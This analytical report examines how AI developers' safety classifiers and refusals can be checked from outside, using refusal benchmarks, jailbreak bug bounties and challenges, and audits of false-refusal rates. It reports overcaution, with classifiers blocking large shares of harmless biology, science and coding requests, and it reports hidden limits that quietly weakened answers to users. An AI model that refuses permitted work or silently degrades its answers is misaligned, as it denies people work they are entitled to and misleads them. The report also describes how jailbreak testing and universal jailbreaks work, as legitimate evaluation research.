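| Prompts | Number | Correct response to a member of the public |
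| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Refuse |
| Legitimate research with serious potential for misuse | 149 | Refuse, but answer verified researchers |
| Harmless biology, including questions close to dangerous topics | 144 | Answer |

Marshall and colleagues sent each prompt to each model ten times. If the company's interface reported that a filter had blocked the request, they counted that as a refusal. Otherwise, three language models voted on whether the answer contained the substance the user had asked for, regardless of any warnings or disclaimers.

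After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio found that the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models on this test refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. If the 66% covers both sets of prompts that models should refuse, GPT-5.6 Sol answered about 135 of 398 on average.

FAR.AI got different results from the same model, which answered none of 72 biology requests without a jailbreak. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in 1,500 attempts. The results may differ because FAR.AI chose requests with little or no legitimate use, while more than a third of the prompts that SecureBio wants models to refuse concern legitimate research. OpenAI may want its model to answer some of those prompts. All 135 answers could in principle have been to prompts in the set of 149 research prompts, but SecureBio's summary doesn't give separate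 results for the two sets.

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34% of the prompts, and OpenAI may have intended it to answer some of them. It probably didn't intend all of those answers, since Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 other models they tested answered every prompt on one particular topic in the most dangerous set. But without a breakdown of the prompts GPT-5.6 Sol answered, the 34% can't serve as a miss rate for OpenAI's classifiers.

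The result for harmless prompts is good news for biologists, because ten of the 24 harmless topics lie close to dangerous ones, and cautious models tend to refuse questions about such topics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the high-risk prompts, more than any other model in Marshall and colleagues' study, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol answered almost all the harmless prompts but refused far fewer of the high-risk ones.

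A set of 144 prompts is too small to check the false-refusal rates that developers aim for. If a model wrongly refuses one or two of them, the true rate for similar questions could be from well under 1% to about 4 or 5%. A test this small couldn't distinguish Anthropic's usual target of 0.1% from a rate of 1%. The prompts are also more awkward than most biology questions, so a model's false-refusal rate on them should be higher than its rate on everyday traffic.

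Tests of the public product can reveal changes that a developer has not announced. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July 2026, several weeks after the first test, with identical prompts and grading:

| Model | High-risk prompts refused, first test | Retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

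Responses to harmless prompts changed by at most about two percentage points. The share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals that came from a filter at the interface rose from none in the first test to almost all in the second. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* treats these shifts as evidence that companies modify their safeguards after release. FAR.AI tested Gemini in the same week as the retest, so its biology result probably describes the stronger configuration and might have been worse in May.

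The results for GPT-5.6 Sol also belong to one period, since OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.6 in August 2026.

SecureBio provides the prompts to developers on request, so they can run the test before a release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives a refusal rate of 64.6% for a model called Beam, the second highest of 13 models. Although outsiders wrote the test, the developer ran it and published the score, so the result isn't independent verification. The result is easier to verify than one from a developer's private test, since SecureBio could send the same prompts to the same model. Developers could train on the prompts, but SecureBio forbids this and keeps a separate set private to detect it.

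### Testing a classifier and testing a whole system

Outside testers see only what the whole system returns. An attack gets through if the trained refusals fail and the classifiers then miss it:

system miss rate = P(trained refusals fail) × P(classifiers miss, given that trained refusals fail)

An outsider can measure the left side, but many combinations on the right would give the same result. Suppose a system lets through 1% of attacks. Three very different classifiers are compatible with this:

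| Attacks that beat trained refusals | Share of these that the classifiers miss | Credit for the classifiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1% | 100 |
| 10% | 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 100% | 1 (none) |

In the last row the classifiers do nothing at all, and a customer could not tell.

Sometimes the interface provides a clue, because it reports a blocked request differently from a refusal that the model wrote itself. Timm and colleagues recorded how often the companies' systems blocked plain harmful requests before the model began to answer. Averaged over their two sets of requests, the shares were:

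| Domain | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 blocked most requests in biology, the one domain where random search found no universal jailbreak against them. This suggests that their filters helped prevent universal jailbreaks there. GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked only 8% of explosives requests at the input stage, yet no attack in that domain was universal. Either the model's trained refusals stopped most of the attacks, or a classifier that monitors its answers did, which these figures don't cover. The leaderboard's zero for explosives is therefore poor evidence of how well OpenAI's input filters work.

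Outside testers can learn little about the classifiers' miss rate even from a visible block. Claude Fable 5's system blocked every plain request, but they can't tell which of those requests would have got past the model's trained refusals.

Outsiders can learn something about what triggers a block by comparing harmless and dangerous tasks. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* found that models which refused more tasks with a concealed hazard also refused more routine laboratory tasks (correlation 0.91). LatchBio attributes this to the safeguards reacting to technical vocabulary. If so, they could block honest researchers who use such words and miss attackers who avoid them. But the correlation is for whole systems, so it can't show whether the classifiers or the models' trained refusals were responsible.

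To measure the classifiers alone, a tester needs a helpful-only model, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests, with the classifiers switched on. Any harmful answer that got through would then be one the classifiers missed. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only model with the biology filters off. A second round with the filters on would have shown how often they miss harmful answers, but only the developer can arrange such a test.

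An analyst who doesn't need separate credits can avoid the problem by counting the trained refusals and classifiers as one safeguard with one probability of failure on demand (PFD). Tests of the public product are well suited to estimating that figure because they cover every component as actually configured, including any faults in how the components work together. The analyst can then no longer multiply two credits, but doing so would have required evidence that the two safeguards are independent.

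## Public challenges and bug bounties

FAR.AI and SecureBio chose what to send to the models they tested. In a bug bounty, a developer offers money to outsiders who find faults, and the outsiders decide how to look for them. A challenge is a bounty with a fixed task and usually a closing date. The task might be to get a protected model to answer eight dangerous questions.

The developer writes the rules and normally judges the entries. The rules cover who may enter, which questions an attack must get the model to answer, how detailed the answers must be, what a winner earns and what entrants may publish. The developer could make a win less likely without improving the classifier, by adding questions, lowering the prize or admitting fewer people.

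### Anthropic's private bounty

In 2024 Anthropic invited people to attack its prototype Constitutional Classifiers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Sharma and colleagues had a language model score the 800 applications for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people. Of these, 183 became active, defined as sending at least 15 queries and triggering at least three blocks. Over two months, participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered.

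HackerOne received 113 reports, of which 85 were valid and in the right domain. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much as a typical answer from a helpful-only model. Nine reports answered more than six questions by this standard, and none answered all ten. When the researchers required about as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

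Anthropic's headline result, that nobody found a universal jailbreak, therefore means that nobody got ten out of ten. Under FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters, eight would be enough, and some of the nine best reports may have reached it at half detail. But those scores probably overstate the attackers' success. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the marking scheme, earning points for answers much less useful than the helpful-only model's.

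Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The bounty did pay for such partial successes, which accounted for nearly all of the $95,000 Anthropic paid out. More than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, and only four included an answer to the hardest.

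Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. They treated their best participant's score of six out of ten as a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. At that rate, the chance of getting detailed answers for ten steps in a row is about 0.6%. They call this model illustrative, and it assumes that the steps are independent. An attacker who could retry a failed step or look it up elsewhere would do better.

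The headline result also excludes the report that seemed to succeed because of the implementation error. Excluding it is fair when measuring the classifier alone, but an analyst assessing the whole safeguard configuration should probably count it as a failure of the safeguards.

### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Constitutional Classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Two days in, Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. (The same number, 339, passed the first level, so the count may leave out people who never got that far.)

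Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another was borderline, because its attack needed substantial changes for some questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, including extra prizes for the two who had not qualified for the original ones.

| | Private bounty, 2024 | Public challenge, February 2025 |
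| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 183 active, from 800 applicants | 339, open entry |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Questions | 10, several kinds of weapon | 8, chemical weapons only |
| Feedback | Usually one resubmission after marking | Automated grading during the challenge |
| Classifiers | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Probably the more usable second version |
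| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case |

The two groups spent similar amounts of time and got opposite results. The most obvious explanation is the change of classifier, since a system that refuses nearly half of all traffic is hard to jailbreak. Anthropic's post doesn't identify the version used in the public challenge, but the chemical-weapons questions match the second version. The entrants, questions and feedback also changed, so the comparison doesn't measure how much robustness Anthropic gave up for usability. Measuring that would require the same attackers to work on both versions under the same rules.

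Anthropic notes that its grader made the challenge easier than a real attack, because a criminal would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also notes that it left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared. Both points are reasonable. But keeping the classifiers unchanged also makes the result more useful, because it applies to one fixed safeguard configuration, unlike most of the government institutes' findings.

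### The case for open challenges

A public challenge draws on a wider range of people than any testing organisation could hire. Entrants can also change an attack after each refusal, whereas FAR.AI's attacks were fixed. The February challenge cost Anthropic about $15 in prizes per hour of entrants' work. Four entries succeeded against a system that had stopped more than 95% of attacks in the company's automated test.

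A public challenge also makes an adverse result hard to hide. The Decoder (2025) had reported the dates of the challenge and Anthropic's plan to publish the results, so a failure to publish them would have been obvious. The four winners also knew they had passed every level. Anthropic published the result within three days of the challenge closing and later named the winners. A developer that receives an adverse result from a private tester faces much less pressure to publish it.

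A successful attack is also good evidence regardless of who finds it. If one entrant gets detailed answers to all eight questions, it doesn't matter that the other entrants were beginners or that the prize was small, though both would matter if nobody had won.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's bounties have offered larger prizes than Anthropic's public challenge, but only to selected entrants and under stricter confidentiality. The first, announced in OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered ChatGPT Agent, and three more followed.

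| Model | Announced or opened | Questions | Prize for a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026, ongoing | Not stated | $50,000 |

The ChatGPT Agent bounty required a single prompt to get answers to all ten questions from a clean chat. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also required the prompt to avoid triggering moderation. This makes the test more realistic, since a flagged user might lose their account. It also makes "no winner" a weaker result, because a prompt that extracted ten harmful answers but triggered moderation once would not win.

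OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions from ten to five, which made winning easier. An attack that works on each question 80% of the time, independently, would succeed on all ten about 11% of the time and on all five about 33% of the time. The results of this programme and the earlier one would therefore not be directly comparable even if OpenAI published them.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the results of its GPT-5.5 bounty. When OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme in July, it announced a doubled prize and a change of model but did not say whether anyone had won an earlier round. The OpenAI system card for GPT-5.6, published the same day, describes safeguard tests by four private organisations and UK AISI but gives no bounty result. OpenAI might have raised the prize because nobody had won, or because somebody had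 and it wanted more entries like that one, so the increase does not show whether anyone won.

Anthropic has left similar gaps. In May 2025 it ran another invitation-only bounty, on classifiers it had not yet released, with rewards of up to $25,000. An update to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) reports that the programme had ended and participants would move on to Claude Opus 4, but does not report what they had found.

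### A thousand hours on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* repeated the figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists the bounty among its tests of the cyber safeguards and describes breaking them as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

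A thousand hours is less than it sounds. If the work in the February 2025 challenge was spread evenly over the week, entrants spent about 2,600 hours before anyone passed all eight levels. Had Anthropic stopped that challenge after 1,000 hours, it could have reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and one turned up within days. Fable 5's classifiers may well be much stronger, but the number of hours can't establish that. (How low a failure rate a run of zero successes can support is a separate statistical question.)

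By September, Anthropic was making a different claim. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". An attack could be universal without being critical if it gave little help beyond what other tools already provide, so readers can't treat the two claims as successive measurements of the same thing.

### What the hours depend on

Sharma and colleagues estimated the total hours that participants spent on the private bounty from usage logs. They divided the logs into blocks of time, counted the blocks in which each person was active, and chose the block length to fit the hours that 69 participants reported. Their 90% confidence interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and they warn that participants may have overstated their time.

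A count of hours spent doesn't distinguish beginners' work from experts', and the invited group ranged from newcomers to full-time bounty hunters. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, although they had grey-box access that bounty entrants normally lack.

Entrants also repeat each other's work. If each of the 183 active participants spent the first ten hours trying the same well-known techniques, those 1,830 hours would test about as much as one person could in ten. Bringing the same people back for later programmes also limits what gets tested. Anthropic started its May 2025 bounty with people from the earlier one, and OpenAI didn't require past applicants to reapply. Returning entrants know the system better, which helps, but they may keep missing the same things.

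The private bounty paid an average of about $20 per estimated hour, which is modest for skilled work, and people who found nothing earned little or nothing. Participants received their money once an answer reached half the helpful-only model's score, so they had little reason to improve an attack further. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. OpenAI offered its GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 prizes only for the first universal jailbreak, which gave entrants a reason to hurry but little reason to report a second one.

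Some of the best attackers may never enter. Anthropic expects criminals to want Fable 5's abilities for financial gain, and a working jailbreak could be worth more to them than a prize. Others may sell their jailbreaks elsewhere. 0DIN, which runs its own bounty programme for generative AI, claims in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that it held 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 before a different one became public. No outsider has confirmed the number, 0DIN was advertising its service, and the 11 may not be universal. But if the claim is even partly true, a developer's own bounty can find nothing while another organisation holds working attacks. Even a bounty entrant might hold an attack back. Someone who had kept a GPT-5.5 jailbreak until July 2026 could have earned twice as much for it, at the risk that another entrant would report it first.

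Where account bans are in force, by contrast, a real attacker may need many hours to do what a challenge participant can do in one. The February participants averaged nearly 900 chat interactions each, and Anthropic did not stop them for repeatedly triggering the classifiers.

### Judges and records

Anthropic had the final say in both of its best-documented tests. In the private bounty, HackerOne's staff processed the reports but graded them with Claude and a marking scheme that Anthropic had designed. The staff could confirm that Anthropic followed its procedure, but they did not give an independent opinion on whether an answer was dangerous.

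In the public challenge, a grader built on Claude decided who passed each level. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes, and it regraded the entries of two people who had stopped one level short. Those errors look minor, but the judgement about which attacks were universal had a much larger effect because it depended on one entry. If Anthropic had called that entry borderline too, it could have announced 3,700 hours without a universal jailbreak from the same conversations. Anthropic also judged a researcher's public claim to have broken Fable 5 and, according to SecurityWeek, rejected it.

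Outsiders can inspect a fair amount of Anthropic's evidence. For the private bounty, Anthropic published the distribution of scores, the results by question, most of the grader's instructions and two partly redacted answers. For the public challenge, it published the number of people who passed each level and the winners' names, so a journalist or an auditor could ask the winners what happened. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same totals for participants and prizes, though Anthropic was HackerOne's client. Outsiders can't regrade the answers, because the full transcripts aren't public.

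Outsiders can check much less about OpenAI's bounties. The GPT-5.5 terms place all prompts, completions, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement, so even a winner could not describe the result. The web address of the original GPT-5.5 announcement now leads to OpenAI's July 2026 terms for the new programme. It is sensible to keep successful prompts secret, but OpenAI could, without helping attackers, publish the number of entrants, the best score and whether anyone won. An outside institute could also judge the entries under the same agreement and confirm those three facts.

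## Checking false-refusal rates from outside

A refusal of a biologist's harmless question proves much less than a harmful answer obtained by a bounty entrant. The harmful answer proves that a model's safeguards can fail, but developers already admit that their models refuse some harmless questions and claim only that this is rare. Measuring the rate requires counting refusals across ordinary use, and only the developer has those records. Someone must also decide which refused requests were harmless, and developers and their customers may disagree.

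### Which refusals count as false

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope. For Claude Fable 5, that scope still includes virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic considers dual-use (useful for both good and harm). A virologist working on a vaccine would call a fallback on a routine question a false refusal, but by Anthropic's definition the classifier worked correctly. One of Anthropic's examples of the difficulty is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

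Some false refusals are intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The right response can also depend on who is asking. Refusing one of Marshall and colleagues' 149 research prompts is correct if a member of the public sent it but a false refusal if a verified researcher did, and the text of the prompt doesn't show who sent it.

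A verifier could report two rates: how often the classifier blocks requests that the developer's policy allows, and how often it blocks harmless requests, whether or not the policy allows them. The gap between them would show how much of the burden on honest users comes from the policy rather than from the classifier's mistakes.

### Published figures and their denominators

Anthropic's published figures are shares of several different things.

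| Safeguards | Figure | Share of what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improved version of the 2024 bounty classifiers | About 1.74% refused | Claude.ai traffic |
| Chemical-weapons classifiers, 2025 | Rise of 0.38 points | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, December 2025 | 0.05% flagged | Queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Fallback in under 5% | Sessions |
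| Fable 5 biology revision, August 2026 | About 85% fewer | Earlier biology fallbacks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 cyber safeguards, September 2026 | 60% fewer | Earlier cyber false positives |

Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% for their new system, about a third lower than the 0.073% of production traffic that a last-generation system refused in their results. They compare the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which suggests a nearly eightfold improvement. Much of the difference between 0.38% and 0.073% probably comes from the thresholds, because Sharma and colleagues set looser limits on refusals than the later team did.

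The Fable 5 figure comes from Anthropic's launch announcement and counts sessions, which can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and each independently had the same chance of a fallback, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. With the same independence assumption, a rate of 0.38% per request would interrupt about 32% of tasks that take 100 requests. A scientist who has a model run a long analysis is therefore far more likely to be interrupted than someone who makes a single request.

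The 85% reduction has no stated starting point, so biology fallbacks could have fallen from 2% of sessions to 0.3%, or from 0.2% to 0.03%. The figure also counts all biology fallbacks, not only mistaken ones, so some of the reduction could come from the new classifier missing more dangerous requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but its post gives no miss rate.

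Part of the 60% reduction for cyber requests comes from a rule change. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the newer model is allowed to help users find software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Blocking a request to find vulnerabilities was correct under the old rule, so allowing it reduces the number of blocks without making the classifier more accurate. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* describes the change as roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users, which is not the same as 60% fewer false positives.

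An average over all traffic can also hide how often a system reroutes requests from a small profession. If 1% of requests concern biology, and the system reroutes 95% of those and 0.5% of everything else, the overall rate is about 1.4%.

overall rate = 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.005 ≈ 1.4%

A developer could truthfully report that 98.6% of requests go through, while biologists could hardly use the product.

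Sharma and colleagues published figures that show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The classifiers that raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. They wrongly flagged 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the researchers think the problem should shrink as classifiers become more capable.

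### Sets of harmless prompts

The easiest outside test is to send a fixed list of harmless prompts and count the refusals. Anyone with an account can do this and repeat it after each update. This gives a false-refusal rate for that list, which may be very different from the rate on real traffic.

Even real conversations can be a poor substitute for current traffic. The systems that Cunningham and colleagues set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. Public collections are also less useful for testing a classifier if its developers used them to tune it. Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds with WildChat and OR-Bench, a large set of prompts for measuring excessive refusals, so an outsider who tested their classifiers on either collection would mostly be confirming that the thresholds were set as intended.

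For cybersecurity, *PurpCode* (2025) tests for false refusals with two sets of requests. One, from the CyberSecEval collection, has 750 wordy but harmless requests for code that could look malicious. The other, XSCode, has 589 short, ordinary coding requests, which six graduate students selected from more than 3,000 candidates. XSCode's score also counts insecure code as a failure, so readers can't convert it directly into a false-refusal rate.

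In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used matched prompts to find out what triggers refusals. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, changing only the target protein. In one task, the model must design a protein that binds to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin on a US government list of dangerous agents. They sent each of the 141 prompts five times to each of 19 models. If a model helps with the human protein but refuses the toxin, the target must be the reason, because the task is the same.

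Refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The prompts include the dual-use versions, so these aren't false-refusal rates. Whether a model should refuse the dual-use prompts is also debatable, because a protein that binds a toxin could be a treatment or a detector. Weidener and colleagues assigned risk levels using official lists and database labels for the target, so the levels are easy to reproduce but don't account for what the user wants to do.

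The system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, can also change the result. When Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on a subset of tasks, refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the three models from other companies. Testers therefore have to publish the system prompt along with the questions.

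Single prompts also leave out much of what a classifier processes in real use. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the checks on Claude Opus 5 cover files, memory, search results and connected tools, and any of these can trigger a fallback. A harmless question can therefore trigger a fallback because of one paragraph in an attached paper, an error that a list of short questions won't reproduce.

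### Tasks from professional work

Around the time of Claude Fable 5's launch, several organisations measured its fallbacks almost by accident. They wanted to compare its abilities with other models' and found that its classifiers kept interrupting the tests. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects their results:

- Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions.
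- Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with verifiable outcomes, recorded refusals on about 35%.
- Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

All three results are compatible with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, because most users' sessions don't involve graduate-level science. The results are useful evidence because the testers didn't choose the tasks to provoke the classifiers. But benchmark tasks are harder and more technical than ordinary requests, and nobody appears to have checked whether each refused task was possibly dangerous.

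Vals AI's scores also show roughly how many questions were refused. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The 37.6-point difference can only come from refused questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5's safeguards must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions, and probably a few more that Opus 4.8 got wrong.

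Working scientists and security staff could run a similar test on a sample of tasks from their own recent work, which would represent their needs much better than exam questions do. They would need to choose the tasks before trying them, because people remember the requests that failed.

### Visible notices and hidden interventions

Testers could make these counts because Anthropic's system recorded each block. Through the API, which developers use to connect their own software, a flagged prompt produced a refusal unless the tester had enabled a fallback. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the system switched to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a log event separate from the answer. A tester who read only the answers would have mistaken Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's.

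A refusal would be more useful to testers if it came with a machine-readable reason, which could identify the classifier that fired, the category of risk, and whether the request or the answer triggered it. Without these details, testers have to infer the reason. Weidener and colleagues assigned each refusal a reason code after the fact, and 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models received the same code, for safety policy, which doesn't identify the classifier that needs fixing. The researchers take this uniformity as a sign that the refusals came from a few standard templates in Anthropic's API rather than from the models' reasoning about each case.

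Notices also let ordinary users report false refusals. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called Fable 5's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" at launch. Reports like his show which topics trigger false refusals, but they can't provide a rate because nobody knows how many requests went through without complaint.

Users can't report an intervention that they can't see. At launch, Fable 5 also had safeguards against requests for help with advanced AI development. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the system weakened its answers to such requests without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's disclosure of this. The possible methods included modifying the prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated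 in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Outsiders couldn't check the 0.03% figure. A weakened answer is neither a refusal nor a fallback, so it would count as a success in every measure described above. To detect it, a tester would have to compare many answers with those from a version of the same model without the limits, and the public had no access to that version. The average may also have hidden a much higher rate for a few customers. If the affected organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the limits could have applied to up to 30% of their requests.

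Researchers and developers objected strongly, and within about a day Anthropic apologised and said it would make these safeguards visible. People learned about the hidden limits from Anthropic's system card, not from an outside test.

### Audited samples of real traffic

The most direct check is to draw a random sample of real requests and count the false refusals. The developer would have to run the sample, but an auditor could choose the sampling method, watch the run and review the results. For 95% confidence, the number of requests depends on the expected rate p and the acceptable margin of error d:

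n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

To measure a rate near 0.38% to within 0.1 percentage points:

n = 3.84 × 0.0038 × 0.9962 / 0.001² ≈ 14,500

An auditor needs about 14,500 random harmless requests to measure the 0.38-point rise in refusals that Sharma and colleagues reported to within 0.1 points. Sharma and colleagues used 5,000 conversations, which gives a margin of about 0.17 points, so the true rise could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 points. Lower rates need much larger samples because the margin has to be smaller to be useful. Measuring Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% rate to within 0.01 points would take about 192,000 requests.

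Reviewers would have to read only the requests the classifier flagged, about 55 of the 14,500 at a rate of 0.38%, and decide which were harmless. Nearly all the remaining requests would be harmless, so a few dangerous ones among them would barely change the result.

To measure a rise in refusals, the auditor also needs a run without the classifier, because the model refuses some harmless requests on its own. Suppose the model alone refuses 1% and the classifier raises this to 1.38%. If the two runs used separate random samples, each would need about 90,000 requests to measure the rise to within 0.1 percentage points. Using the same requests and the same model answers in both runs reduces the number to about 14,500, because the model's own refusals cancel out. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live traffic without blocking anything.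 An auditor could use the same arrangement, but a customer can't set it up.

The sample has to represent the people the claim covers. Sharma and colleagues drew theirs from free and Pro users of Claude.ai, so it provides little evidence about companies that use the API. OpenAI has a method that replays past ChatGPT conversations with a new model before launch. It leaves out users who don't let the company use their data to improve models, and conversations that include images or other media. If one request in 200 came from a working biologist, a random sample of 14,500 requests would contain only about 70 from biologists. An auditor who wanted to measure the false-refusal rate for biologists would need to sample them separately.

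When people rephrase and retry a refused question, one harmless question can produce several refusals. Sampling one request per user avoids this. Frustrated users may also leave. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. If the users a classifier frustrates most stop using the product, the measured rate will fall even though the classifier hasn't improved. Running the same sample of old requests through the old and new versions of the classifier would show how much of the fall came from changes to the classifier.

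### Measuring both error rates together

False refusals create pressure to loosen a safeguard, and a miss rate measured before the change may no longer apply. Results for Claude Fable 5, for example, can easily mislead if their dates are ignored. It blocked all of FAR.AI's plain biology requests in June and July 2026, when its classifier was designed to block almost all biology queries. A classifier that detected only the subject of a request, not whether it was dangerous, could have achieved the same result.

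In August, Anthropic narrowed the classifier and reported the 85% reduction in fallbacks. Anyone who combined July's perfect block rate with August's lower fallback rate would be describing a safeguard configuration that never existed. The cyber figures have a similar problem, because the classifier Anthropic added at the end of June flagged more harmless coding work than the one used for the launch figure.

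A verifier can avoid this by mixing harmless and dangerous prompts in one test, sending them through the same kind of account over the same few days, and having the developer confirm that the configuration did not change. Weidener and colleagues' matched prompts suit this kind of test. They summarised each model's results with Youden's J, a standard statistic for diagnostic tests:

J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

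A perfect model has a J of 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing has a J of 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', with no improvement in detecting dual-use requests. A tester who looked only at refusal rates could have mistaken the most cautious model for the most accurate one.

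One weakness of Youden's J is that it treats a percentage point of misses as equal to a percentage point of false refusals. A developer worried about biological weapons would accept many false refusals to prevent one miss, while a company selling a coding assistant might not. J also depends on a clear line between refusing and helping. Nine of the 18 frontier models in the study sometimes hedged on dual-use prompts and then helped anyway, and a simple count of refusals doesn't capture this. The two separate rates from one configuration are more useful to an analyst than J, because only the miss rate enters a LOPA calculation.

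## The Claude Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls against a specific AI model for the first time, after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic switched the model off, trained a new classifier and restored the model on 1 July. It claimed that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Most of the evidence is still private, so outsiders can check little of what either side claimed.

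### From launch to suspension

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. An Anthropic spokesperson explained the difference in Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use* and said that Fable 5 without safeguards would be "exceptionally strong at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The public release therefore depended heavily on the classifiers, which SC Media describes as a two-stage cascade that starts with an activation probe.

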